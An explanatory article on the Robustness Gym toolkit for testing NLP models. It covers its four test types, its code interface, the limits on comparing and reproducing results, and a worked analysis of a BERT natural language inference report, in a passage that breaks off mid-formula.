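# Robustness Gym: one interface for subpopulations, transformations, evaluation sets and adversarial attacks

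## Four kinds of robustness test and the problem of 2020

Robustness Gym is an open-source Python toolkit for testing natural language processing (NLP) models, which classify, summarize or answer questions about text. Researchers at Stanford University, Salesforce Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill released it in January 2021. They wanted testers to be able to run four kinds of test, which had previously needed separate programs, through one interface and read the scores in a single report. All four test robustness, which is how well a model maintains its performance on inputs that differ from its ordinary test data. Shared software like this raises the question of whether it makes results more comparable or mainly easier to produce.

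### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually measure a model by holding back part of a dataset. They train the model on most of a collection of film reviews, say, and then count how often it labels the remaining reviews correctly as positive or negative. Both portions come from the same source, so the score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more reviews from that source, but it reveals little about how the model will do on other data. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the toolkit, gives the example of a model that detects names in news articles. The model goes out of date as new people and companies enter the news, and a test on old articles doesn't reveal this.

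The held-back portion also shares the quirks of the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models of the time, which scored 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. On sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great," BERT was wrong 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. The test was a little unfair because the sentences came from templates and concerned airlines, while the models had learned sentiment from film reviews, but a reader of English would easily understand them.

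An average score can also hide a model's failures on small parts of the data. In *Slice-based Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) made an artificial dataset in which more than 95% of the points follow a simple rule and two small pockets break it. An ordinary neural network had an overall F1 score of 96.56 out of 100, but scored only 52.94 and 68.75 in the two pockets. Chen and colleagues called critical subsets like these "slices". Robustness Gym, which shares an author with that paper, widened the term to cover any collection of examples used to evaluate a model.

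A survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, puts the idea formally. Let *D* be the distribution of the training data, which consists of pairs (*x*, *y*) of a text and its correct label, and let *f* be the model. Now draw test pairs (*x′*, *y′*) from some other distribution *D′*. The model's robust accuracy is

E₍ₓ′,ᵧ′₎∼D′ [ *f*(*x′*) = *y′* ],

which is simply the share of *D′* that it gets right. Everything hangs on the choice of *D′*, so a model is never robust in general, only robust to something. Researchers can make *D′* synthetically, by editing texts, or find it in nature, in another dialect or on another website. Success on one need not carry over to the other: Wang and colleagues cite work on image models in which robustness to synthetic changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and they consider the question underexplored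 for text. They also find the definition shakier for tasks such as summarization, where no single answer is correct and the scoring methods are themselves unreliable.

### The four idioms

Goel and colleagues sort the ways of making a robustness test into four types, which they call idioms, and illustrate each with film reviews from IMDB.

A subpopulation is a set of existing examples that share a property. Robustness Gym gives the example of reviews shorter than 50 words. The tester doesn't edit the examples, so their labels stay correct and the model's existing predictions can be reused. Because these texts belong to the ordinary test data, a low score reveals a weakness hidden by the average but doesn't measure how the model would handle unfamiliar text.

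A transformation edits the examples by a fixed method that ignores the model's answers. In the film-review case the tester replaces words with their synonyms and checks that the model still responds correctly. The trouble here is the label. Testers generally assume that an edited review keeps its old label, but Wang and colleagues describe a study of several existing editing techniques in which a significant portion of the edited texts did not, or left human raters disagreeing about the new label. A poor score on such texts is partly the fault of the edit. (Some transformations change the right answer on purpose, in which case the model ought to change its answer too.)

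An adversarial attack is a search for edits that make one particular model answer wrongly. Goel and colleagues imagine a tester who makes a model misclassify reviews by adding the nonsense string "aaaabbbb" to the end of them. Their shorter conference version of June 2021 uses "aabbccaa", which pushes the model towards a positive prediction. Attacks can be much subtler. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but as negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect".

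Morris and colleagues break an attack into four parts. A goal function determines whether the model's output counts as a failure, and constraints rule out edits that stray too far from the original, for instance in meaning or grammar. A transformation generates candidate edits, and a search method queries the model repeatedly and keeps the most promising ones. A synonym swap is therefore a transformation if a program picks synonyms from a thesaurus without using the model, and an attack if the program keeps trying synonyms until the model fails, in which case the resulting texts depend on the model attacked.

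Finally, an evaluation set is a separate dataset that the tester finds or writes, such as a batch of new film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist. Writing new reviews takes far more human effort than filtering or editing old ones, but each is a text that a person might really have produced. Goel and colleagues note that the four idioms don't cover every kind of test.

### One tool for each idiom

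In 2020 a tester could find good software for any one of these idioms, though some of it had started life with another purpose.

For subpopulations there was *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), a tool for studying a model's mistakes. Its users replace a vague description such as "long questions" with an exact query, such as questions of more than 20 words. There was also *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), originally built to produce training labels without hand labelling. The Stanford group later added "slicing functions", short pieces of code that decide whether an example belongs to a subset.

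For transformations, there was nlpaug, a library by Edward Ma that can imitate typing errors and swap in synonyms. Its PyPI page describes it as a way to generate extra training data and does not mention testing. Two rival packages provided attacks. TextAttack included 16 from the literature. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) offered 15, including some that rewrite whole sentences, which TextAttack's stricter framework did not accommodate. The usual tool for writing evaluation sets was CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues released with their paper. A CheckList user writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each gap, and the program produces every combination.

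| Tool | Main idiom | What the tester supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errudite | Subpopulation | A query in Errudite's own language | A saved group with its size and error rate |
| Snorkel | Subpopulation | A slicing function in Python | A table of the matching examples |
| nlpaug | Transformation | Texts and a choice of edit | Edited texts, with no score |
| TextAttack | Attack | A model and an attack "recipe" | Attack results as text, a spreadsheet file or a web table |
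| OpenAttack | Attack | A model wrapped as a "victim" | Success rate, text quality and running cost |
| CheckList | Evaluation set | Templates and word lists | A failure rate for each test |

Some tools fit more than one of these categories. CheckList also has built-in edits that introduce typos and change names, Errudite can rewrite examples as well as select them, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that TextAttack is not limited to adversarial attacks. Still, they knew of no tool that covered all four kinds of test, so anyone who wanted to test broadly had to write code to combine several tools.

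That code had to do more than move files around, because the tools measured different things. Zeng and colleagues report that BERT got 90.31% of the SST-2 test set right, and that an attack called TextFooler succeeded against it 90% of the time. By their definition, an attack starts from a text that the model classified correctly, so BERT's accuracy after the attack works out at roughly 9%. CheckList's "invariance" tests count the cases in which the model's answer changes after an edit that should make no difference, whether or not the original answer was right. Testers can therefore run them on unlabeled texts, but can't convert the result into an accuracy.

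### Three complaints

Goel and colleagues organized their case for a new toolkit around three complaints.

They call the first the paradox of choice, meaning that a tester has many possible tests, such as for gender bias or longer inputs, and little help in deciding which to run next. They argue that CheckList and TextAttack make particular tests easy to write but don't help with this decision. Ribeiro and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they offer CheckList as a guide to what to test. It prompts users to go through a list of language abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and in their user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. Both positions can be right, because a checklist helps testers remember what to test but doesn't account for their budget or the results of earlier tests.

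Goel and colleagues offer written advice as a remedy, rather than code. For example, they advise testers with little computing power to begin with subpopulations and avoid attacks. They describe this advice as a start on the problem and say there is no "silver bullet". The conference version leaves out the complaint.

Robustness Gym uses the term "idiomatic lock-in" for the situation in the table above, in which testers who adopt a tool tend to run the kind of test it supports. Of the three complaints, a common interface addresses this one most directly, because it treats the output of every idiom as the same sort of object.

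The last complaint, workflow fragmentation, concerns what happens after the tests have run. Results sit in several programs, each with its own way of saving them, and none with proper version numbers or support for sharing. To find out how much testers reported in public, Goel and colleagues turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models. Whoever uploads a model there can attach a "model card", a free-form description with a place for evaluation results. On 22 September 2020 they collected every card on the site:

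| | Number | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3,301 | 100% |
| Models with a card | 2,133 | 64.6% |
| Models with a non-empty card | 922 | 27.9% |
| Models with any evaluation information | 197 | 6.0% |

The 6.0% covers evaluation of any kind, including a plain accuracy score, so the share of models with robustness results can only have been the same or smaller. Most of the models that reported no evaluation had no card or a blank one (2,379 of all 3,301 models). Among the 922 cards with any text, about one in five included a result.

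Goel and colleagues conclude that reporting was still difficult. Their count fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if uploaders had no interest in reporting, in which case better software would help much less. Their finding that people reported results with little consistency, even for models that did the same task, is arguably more damaging.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

Nazneen Rajani, who led the project at Salesforce, told VentureBeat at the release that the toolkit was a "one-stop-shop to run and compare" many kinds of test. "Compare" could mean at least three things, and the cases that follow depend on which of these comparisons are valid given the numbers.

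Comparison across models tests two models on the same slice. Ribeiro and colleagues gave BERT and RoBERTa the same sentences, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which a model should not call negative. BERT failed on 84.8% of them and RoBERTa on 7.2%. The texts and the scoring were identical, so the gap reflects the models. Their SST-2 scores were about two points apart, too close to predict a gap this large.

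Comparison across tests puts one model's scores on two different slices side by side. Goel and colleagues mean this when they write of comparing results from all four idioms with a few clicks. In their conference paper, a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another gets 90.9% right on the ordinary test set and 65.8% on a version with typing errors. The drop is real, but it would have been smaller if the program had put fewer errors into each sentence. Printing both scores in one report is therefore not enough to show that typing errors hurt this model more than paraphrases do. A tester would also need some reason to think the two edits are equally severe.

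Comparison across studies, meaning between results from different papers or teams, was probably in the worst state in 2020. Morris and colleagues complain that researchers tested their attacks on different samples of data and against different models, which left no fair way to rank them. Wu and colleagues found that even a shared description was not enough. They gave participants the same description of an error type from an earlier published analysis and asked them to reproduce the group. The resulting groups held between 13.8% and 45.2% of the model's errors.

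## How the toolkit turns every test into a slice

In 2020, a tester who ran an attack with TextAttack and a negation test with CheckList got a success rate from the first and a failure rate from the second. Goel and colleagues removed this mismatch in Robustness Gym by making every test produce a slice, which is a dataset with one row per example and columns for the text, the label and anything else worth keeping. The documentation lists four ways to make a slice from an existing dataset: using it whole, filtering it, editing it or attacking it. The same code can score the result in each case.

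This uniformity makes some tests harder to score. A slice of edited reviews holds the edited texts and their labels, so the obvious score is the share that the model labels correctly. CheckList's invariance tests instead count the model's answers that change after an edit, which also requires the original texts. A Robustness Gym user who wants this number has to match each edited text with its original and write code to compare the model's answers.

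### Loading and annotating the data

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sentiment model copes with long sentences, and has ten labeled sentences in a file. One line loads them:

```python
data = Dataset.from_json("sentences.jsonl")
```

The `Dataset` class extends one that Hugging Face publishes, so the tester could equally have fetched any dataset in Hugging Face's library by name.

Many tests need more than the raw text. To find sentences that mention a person, for example, a tester needs some program to recognize names, and spaCy, a free library that splits text into words and tags them, can do it. Such programs take time to run, and several tests may need the same output. Robustness Gym therefore separates producing this side information from using it. A `CachedOperation` runs once over the dataset and stores its output next to each example:

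```python
data = SpacyOp()(batch_or_dataset=data, columns=["text"])
```

Testers can wrap their own functions in the same way. Each function receives a batch of examples and the names of the columns to read, and must return a list with one entry per example. Because the column name is an argument, a function written for a "text" column also works on a dataset that calls the column "sentence".

Robustness Gym's *Quickstart*, a tutorial that uses four sentences, shows both how caching is meant to work and how easy it is to get wrong. The developers first write a function that splits each sentence into words and counts them. They then criticize it because splitting is a basic step that should happen only once, and write a `CachedOperation` to do the splitting. But their revised counting function fetches a cached result, discards it and splits the sentences again. The waste is too small to notice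 on four short sentences. Still, if the toolkit's own developers made this mistake, new users presumably did too.

A more serious problem appears in an example from a later release, in which Goel and colleagues had renamed the class `Operation`. The counting function there uses spaCy's word list if the tester has already run spaCy, and otherwise splits the text at spaces. "I wouldn't, honestly." is three words when split at spaces but six units in spaCy, which separates "n't" from "would" and counts punctuation marks. Two people could run the same length test on the same data and get different slices because only one had run spaCy beforehand.

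### What a SliceBuilder returns

With the data in place, the tester builds the slices:

```python
by_length = NumTokensSubpopulation(intervals=[(0, 10), ("90%", "100%")])
data, slices, membership = by_length(batch_or_dataset=data, columns=["text"])
```

`NumTokensSubpopulation` is one of the toolkit's SliceBuilders, the classes that take a dataset and return slices. It groups examples by length, and here the tester has requested one group of sentences with up to 10 words and another with the longest 10%.

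Every SliceBuilder returns the same three things, whichever idiom it belongs to. `data` is the original dataset, in which each example is tagged with the slices it belongs to. `slices` is a list of new datasets, two in this case. `membership` is a matrix with a row for each example and a column for each slice. Each entry is 1 if the example is in the slice and 0 if it isn't.

The table below gives the lengths of ten sentences, counting words by splitting at spaces. The two middle columns are the membership matrix. The last column is not part of the matrix and shows whether an imaginary model labeled each sentence correctly.

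| Sentence | Words | 0–10 words | Longest 10% | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The short slice holds sentences 1 to 5 and the slice for the longest 10% holds only sentence 10, so sentences 6 to 9 are in neither. An example can also be in more than one slice. Goel and colleagues write the intervals (0, 10) and (10, 20) as [0, 10] and [10, 20], which include both ends, so a sentence of exactly ten words would be in both. Scores on overlapping slices aren't independent evidence of weakness.

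The matrix also explains why subpopulations cost so little to score. Write *M*ᵢⱼ for the entry in row *i* and column *j*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the model got example *i* right and 0 if not. The accuracy on slice *j* is

Σᵢ *M*ᵢⱼ *c*ᵢ / Σᵢ *M*ᵢⱼ,

that is, the number of correct answers in the slice divided by its size. For the short sentences this is 4/5, or 80%, against 70% on all ten. For the longest 10% it is 0/1, a score of zero from a single sentence that says almost nothing about long sentences in general. The model ran only once on each sentence, and the tester could now add a hundred more subpopulations without running it again. On the project's GitHub page, Goel and colleagues give an example that works this way. They run a sentiment model over a dataset, save its predictions as an extra column, and then score a slice of sentences with negations from the saved column.

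Code for the other three idioms looks much the same:

```python
# Transformation: two edited copies of the dataset
eda = EasyDataAugmentation(num_transformed=2)
data, edited, edited_membership = eda(batch_or_dataset=data, columns=["text"])

# Attack: the builder needs a model as well as the data
attack = TextAttack.from_recipe(recipe="BAEGarg2019", model=wrapped_model)

# Evaluation set: an existing dataset, used whole
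new_reviews = Slice(Dataset.from_json("new_reviews.jsonl"))
```

Easy Data Augmentation randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words. In this call it edits the text column, and the old labels carry over. The interface doesn't warn the user if an edit has made a label wrong. An evaluation set needs no SliceBuilder because there is nothing to filter or edit.

The toolkit wraps existing software wherever it can. TextAttack supplies the attacks, and the index of Robustness Gym's documentation lists transformations that use nlpaug and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Built-in subpopulations include ones based on length, particular phrases, how rare the named entities are, and how many words two texts share.

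Since a slice is a dataset, the output of one SliceBuilder can be the input of another. Goel and colleagues describe an expert user who combines Easy Data Augmentation with a length-based subpopulation. The order of these steps matters, although "short sentences with random edits" could fairly describe the result either way. If a tester picks sentences of up to 10 words and then edits them, some may end up with 11 words. Editing first and picking afterwards prevents this.

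### Percentiles and fixed cutoffs

The two intervals in the example look alike in the code but behave differently when the data changes. Suppose the ten sentences above came from film reviews, and a second tester runs the same builder on ten text messages of 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 11 words.

| | Film reviews | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the 0–10 slice | 5 | 9 |
| Their lengths | 4 to 10 words | 3 to 9 words |
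| Sentences in the longest 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Its length | 30 words | 11 words |

The fixed cutoff selects sentences of at most 10 words in both datasets, but the cutoff for the "longest 10%" is 30 words in the film reviews and 11 in the text messages. A model that goes wrong only beyond 20 words would fail on the longest slice of the film reviews and do well on that of the text messages. If two papers each reported a score for "the longest 10%", their results would appear to conflict because the sentence lengths differed.

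Percentiles do have the advantage of fixing the size of the slice. On 10,000 examples, the longest 10% is about 1,000 examples whatever their lengths, enough for a fairly stable score. A fixed cutoff might catch thousands of examples in one dataset and none in another. A cutoff of 20 words or more finds two of the film reviews and no text messages. Even slices made with the same fixed cutoff can differ in average length, since the short film reviews average 7.2 words and the short text messages 6.1.

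Percentile bounds work for comparing models on the same data, because the slice contains the same sentences for every model. Across studies, they work only if both studies used the same dataset or the papers also report the lengths at which the slices begin and end. Goel and colleagues use both percentiles and fixed lengths as bounds in their examples, without saying when to prefer one.

The interval notation can also mislead. In TextFlint, a similar toolkit from another group, the bounds of an interval are either percentiles or positions in a sorted list. The interval from 0 to 10 selects the first ten examples in that list, whereas in Robustness Gym it selects every example of up to 10 words. Copying the numbers from one toolkit to the other would produce a different test without an error message.

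### Collecting slices and printing a report

Slices go into a TestBench, a collection with a name, a task and a version number:

```python
bench = TestBench(
    identifier=Identifier(_name="LengthTests"),
    task=BinarySentiment(),
    version="0.1.0",
)
bench.add_slices(slices)
bench.save("length_tests")
```

The task tells the program which scores to compute, so testers don't have to choose them. The version number follows a convention from software known as semantic versioning, in which the three parts stand for major changes, minor additions and small fixes. After adding slices, a user calls `bump_minor()` and 0.1.0 becomes 0.2.0. In the examples that Goel and colleagues give, the user makes this call by hand. If somebody adds slices and forgets, there will be two different collections with the same name and number, which is precisely the confusion that versions are supposed to prevent.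 (In later releases the developers moved to a class named `DevBench`.)

The last step produces the Robustness Report:

```python
report = bench.create_report(model)
latex = report.latex()
```

The report lists every slice with its size and the model's scores, grouped by idiom, and the second line turns it into a figure for the appendix of a paper. For several tasks, the toolkit also has Standard Reports, which run a ready-made TestBench with slices from all four idioms. Beginners can generate one from a web page by picking a task, a dataset and a model from menus. Standard Reports are the toolkit's strongest contribution to comparability, because everyone who runs the same one uses the same tests.

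Testers can also create a report from any table of scores, including scores they computed outside Robustness Gym, so a report's appearance doesn't guarantee that its scores came from a versioned TestBench.

### What a second tester needs

Goel and colleagues write that the toolkit records each slice's provenance, meaning its data source and the sequence of SliceBuilders that made it. They argue that someone who receives the TestBench can inspect this record and repeat the evaluation "even without the original code". How far this holds depends on whether the recipient gets the altered texts, a random seed, or only the record of how the texts were made.

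A saved TestBench should include every edited sentence word for word, because Goel and colleagues describe a TestBench as containing the slices themselves, and slices are datasets. It also includes the provenance, which records how each slice was made. It may not include the random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, which would allow the same choices to be reproduced. Goel and colleagues don't mention a seed in their paper, and none of the code in the paper or the introductory guides sets one, even when calling Easy Data Augmentation, which edits at random.

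With the stored texts, a second tester can score a new model on exactly the sentences that the first model saw. A gap between the models then comes from the models. This is the safest basis for a comparison, although there are reasons not to rely on it every time. Some data is private. Goel and colleagues mention clinical notes and customer records, which a hospital or company could hardly publish inside a TestBench. Fixed texts also wear out, since developers may tune their models to them, and Goel and colleagues warn of this danger with public evaluation sets. (With attacks there is the further difficulty that the stored texts depend on the model the tester attacked.)

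A recipe plus a seed would let the second tester regenerate the same texts without being sent them, but only if the software had not changed. In a later release, the toolkit automatically names the column of spaCy output after the settings that produced it, including the language model and the options. This record is useful, but it omits spaCy's version number, and a new version may split sentences differently. A recipe that calls GPT-3 works only as long as OpenAI keeps that model running.

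In the toolkit's later release, a SliceBuilder returns only the slices and the membership matrix, so the line above that was written for three results would stop with an error.

With a recipe and no seed, the second tester gets the same kind of test with different typing errors or synonyms. Each answer is either right or wrong, so its variance is at most 1/4. If the program edits each text independently, redrawing the edits therefore changes the accuracy with a standard deviation of at most 50/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of texts. On 10,000 texts that is at most half a point, which is small compared with the drop of about 25 points that typing errors caused in Goel and colleagues' test of BERT. On 100 texts it is up to five points, enough to reverse the order of two similar models. Software changes are worse in one respect, because a new list of synonyms shifts the average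 accuracy and a larger sample doesn't correct that.

Subpopulations are least affected by these problems. Selecting sentences of up to 10 words involves no randomness, so a second tester can recreate the slice from the source data and the recipe, as long as both testers count words the same way.

The claim about doing without the original code is weakest for tests that users write themselves. In the paper's example of a custom transformation, the tester names it "MyTransformation" and passes in a function. A history with only a dataset's name and "MyTransformation" doesn't show how to rebuild the slice, so a colleague would have to use the stored texts or ask for the code.

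### Contemplate, Create, Consolidate

Goel and colleagues present the pipeline as part of a loop that testers repeat as long as a model is in use. Testers Contemplate what to test next, Create the slices, and Consolidate them in a TestBench and a report, which informs the next decision. The code above covers Create and Consolidate. Contemplate is a set of written guidelines organized around the task, the purpose of the test, the available resources and the results so far.

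For natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Goel and colleagues suggest starting with negation, because earlier research had found it difficult for models. They advise anyone worried about security, such as the operator of a spam filter, to concentrate on attacks. They also recommend moving from easy tests to hard ones, and from large slices to small ones that matter to the model's users.

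The advice to testers without a graphics processor, the kind of chip that makes large models fast, is to prefer subpopulations, because the other idioms need more predictions from the model. With a test set of 1,000 texts, the model has to label each text once, which the tester would want anyway, and subpopulations need no further predictions. Two edited copies of the dataset need 2,000 new predictions. An attack that tries 50 edits on each text needs 50,000, and some attacks also run a second language model to propose the edits.

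This advice is sensible, but it steers people with small budgets towards one kind of result. A team that follows it may produce a report with dozens of slices and still know little about how its model handles misspelled or unfamiliar text.

Goel and colleagues also suggest keeping old tests and rerunning them whenever the model changes, as programmers do to check that an update hasn't broken anything. A slice defined by a percentile, unlike one defined by a fixed cutoff, can lose examples when new data is added. If the tester in the example adds ten new reviews, each longer than 30 words, and rebuilds the slices, two longer reviews replace the 30-word sentence in "longest 10%". The score on that slice could then rise from zero even though the model is the same. Rerunning the stored slices avoids this, and the new reviews can go into their own slice under a new version number.

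## Case 1: a robustness report for BERT on natural language inference

Goel and colleagues give an example of a Robustness Report for a BERT model that does natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

The sentences come from SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 English sentence pairs that people wrote and labeled, with the three labels about equally common (Stanford NLP Group, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport." In another pair, the premise describes an older and a younger man smiling, and the hypothesis adds that they are laughing at some cats. Four of five annotators labeled that pair neutral, and the fifth labeled it entailment. When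 no label gets a majority, the pair is left unlabeled and testers exclude it.

The model, `textattack/bert-base-uncased-snli`, is a public one from the TextAttack team. Its Hugging Face repository contains a 113-byte file of evaluation results but no README, where a model card would go. A count of model cards, like the one Goel and colleagues made in 2020, would not include those results.

### The report

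The table omits one of the report's 14 rows, an adversarial attack called BAE that brought accuracy down to 80.3%. E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

| Idiom | Slice | Accuracy | F1 | True labels, % (E/N/C) | Model's answers, % (E/N/C) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | SNLI | 90.9 | 90.9 | 34/33/33 | 33/33/34 | 9,840 |
| Transformation | Easy Data Augmentation | 82.3 | 82.2 | 34/33/33 | 28/36/36 | 9,840 |
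| Transformation | Synonym substitution | 75.4 | 75.1 | 34/33/33 | 24/36/40 | 9,840 |
| Transformation | Keyboard errors | 65.8 | 65.4 | 34/33/33 | 24/33/44 | 9,140 |
| Subpopulation | High word overlap | 92.7 | 91.9 | 52/29/19 | 51/30/20 | 1,980 |
| Subpopulation | Low word overlap | 90.5 | 89.6 | 20/33/47 | 20/33/46 | 2,040 |
| Subpopulation | High overlap in grammar | 93.2 | 92.2 | 53/24/23 | 51/24/25 | 1,990 |
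| Subpopulation | Low overlap in grammar | 90.2 | 89.7 | 20/39/41 | 20/39/41 | 2,100 |
| Subpopulation | Possessive preposition in hypothesis | 90.9 | 90.9 | 39/34/27 | 36/35/29 | 585 |
| Subpopulation | Quantifier in hypothesis | 88.2 | 88.3 | 38/34/28 | 39/34/28 | 170 |
| Subpopulation | Negation in hypothesis | 90.8 | 86.0 | 22/17/61 | 23/13/64 | 109 |
| Subpopulation | Preposition of time in hypothesis | 87.7 | 86.0 | 13/61/25 | 13/61/25 | 106 |
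| Subpopulation | Negation in premise | 79.5 | 79.5 | 31/38/31 | 38/26/36 | 39 |

F1 for each label is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the model's predictions of that label that were correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of pairs with that label that the model found. Goel and colleagues don't say how they averaged the three labels' scores, but weighting the labels equally fits the numbers best. On the 109 pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, F1 is 4.8 points below accuracy. Only 18 or 19 of these pairs are neutral, and the model answered "neutral" 14 times, so it missed at least four. With equal weighting, those few misses lower F1 more than they lower accuracy.

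The four overlap slices contain the sentence pairs with the most or least overlap in words or grammatical structure. Each holds slightly more than 20% of the data, which suggests that the builders took the top and bottom 20% and that ties added a few pairs. The report doesn't give the cutoffs, which another team would need for a comparison.

The report's SNLI score probably comes from the validation split rather than the official test set. Both splits contain 10,000 pairs, according to TensorFlow's *snli* page. Removing the unlabeled pairs leaves 9,824 in the test split and 9,842 in the validation split, according to *BERT Base fine tuned on SNLI*, the Hugging Face card for a similar model. The report lists a size of 9.84K, which fits the validation split. Developers often use validation data to choose between versions of a model, which can slightly inflate the score. That hardly matters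 here, since the similar model scored 91.05% on validation and 90.88% on test, but comparing the report's 90.9% with published test scores still means comparing results on different sentences.

### What the typing errors did

The most striking result is that BERT's accuracy falls from 90.9% to 65.8% when the sentences contain keyboard errors. By comparison, a 2015 system that worked from single words and pairs of words scored 78.2% on clean text, according to the Stanford NLP Group's list of published results.

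The errors come from nlpaug, which replaces letters with their neighbors on the keyboard. Goel and colleagues don't report their settings, but nlpaug's current defaults change about 30% of the words in a sentence and about 30% of the letters in each of those words, skipping words of fewer than four letters. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" might become "A soccer gane with multiple males plauimg". A person can still read that, but few people make so many typos.

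The two columns of class shares show how often the model gave each answer, which accuracy doesn't. Goel and colleagues point out that about a third of the pairs are contradictions, but the model answered "contradiction" 44% of the time on the misspelled text. With all three transformations, the model also answered "entailment" less often than it was the correct answer, by 10 points with keyboard errors, 10 with synonyms and 6 with Easy Data Augmentation. With keyboard errors, nearly all of that difference went to "contradiction", while with Easy Data Augmentation it was split evenly between "contradiction" and "neutral".

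One possible reason is a shortcut that NLI models are known to learn. The researcher He He (2022), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, lists two of them: models associate shared words with entailment, and negation words with contradiction. A typing error in one sentence breaks the match with the other, so a model that relied on shared words would see fewer entailments. Goel and colleagues didn't test this explanation. (Some edits may also have changed the right answer, particularly the synonyms.)

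Class shares show only the net movement between labels. The model was wrong on 34.2% of the misspelled pairs, and the drift towards "contradiction" accounts for about 11 of those points. The errors behind the other 23 or so cancel out in the shares. For example, 33% of the pairs were neutral and the model answered "neutral" 33% of the time, but it may have mislabeled many neutral pairs and wrongly called just as many others neutral. A confusion matrix, which tabulates true labels against the model's answers, would show whether it did.

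The keyboard row also has about 700 fewer pairs than the other two transformations, and Goel and colleagues don't explain why. My best guess is that the program dropped pairs it couldn't edit, since a hypothesis such as "The man is sad" has no word of four letters.

The missing pairs do not change the main finding. The model's accuracy would have been 68.2% if it had labeled them all correctly and 61.1% if it had labeled them all wrongly. Both figures are far below 90.9%, and also below the 75.4% for synonyms. The missing pairs could have accounted for a smaller difference between rows, and comparing two models would require checking that both had lost the same pairs.

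Ranking the three transformations is riskier, because the rows don't include the number of edits in each sentence. The model did 7 points better on Easy Data Augmentation than on synonyms alone, but this may only be because the synonym program changed more words.

### How much 39 pairs can show

The lowest score among the subpopulations is 79.5%, for premises that contain a negation. This slice has only 39 pairs, and the model got eight wrong. At its usual 90.9% accuracy, it would have got three or four wrong, so the drop comes from four or five pairs. This is weak evidence for the earlier finding that negation is hard for NLI models.

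A confidence interval puts a number on this. If the 39 pairs are a random sample of all such pairs, a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the model's true accuracy in about 95% of samples. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* pairs, with *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 31/39 this works out at 76.8% ± 12.4 points. The same calculation for the other small slices gives:

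| Slice | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in premise | 31 of 39 | 79.5% | 64% to 89% |
| Preposition of time in hypothesis | 93 of 106 | 87.7% | 80% to 93% |
| Negation in hypothesis | 99 of 109 | 90.8% | 84% to 95% |
| Quantifier in hypothesis | 150 of 170 | 88.2% | 83% to 92% |
| Possessive preposition in hypothesis | 532 of 585 | 90.9% | 88% to 93% |

The interval for negated premises runs from a score as low as the one with typing errors to just below the model's ordinary accuracy. The interval for negated hypotheses, based on 109 pairs, is about half as wide and comfortably includes the ordinary accuracy. The 11-point gap between the two negation rows has an interval of about −1 to 27 points if the two groups don't overlap, so the report doesn't establish that negation is harder in the premise than in the hypothesis. There is a hint that negated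 premises are harder than usual, because a model with a true accuracy of 90.9% would make eight or more mistakes on 39 pairs only about 2% of the time, though that is weaker evidence in a table with nine such rows.

Collecting more data of the same kind would be inefficient, because SNLI's premises are photo captions and people rarely describe a photograph by what isn't in it. Estimating accuracy on negated premises to within three points either way would take roughly 700 of them. At SNLI's rate of 39 in 9,842 pairs, that means more than 170,000 held-out pairs. Writing new examples would take less work, and researchers have built many such "challenge sets", each focused on one difficulty. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that models trained on SNLI and two related datasets still failed a few of these sets, whereas sentiment classifiers did well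 on stress tests.

### Different mixes of answers

Subpopulations are hard to compare because they differ both in size and in their proportions of the three labels. Among pairs with high word overlap, 52% are entailments, against 20% of those with low overlap. When the hypothesis contains a negation, 61% are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 61% on those pairs and about 33% on the whole dataset. The model's score of 90.8% on the negation pairs is therefore poor evidence that it understands negation, because it could get many of them right just by associating negation words with contradiction.

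The mix can also lower a score without any help from the property that defines the slice. If *w*ᵧ is the share of label *y* in a slice and *a*ᵧ is the model's accuracy on pairs with that label, then

accuracy = Σᵧ *w*ᵧ *a*ᵧ.

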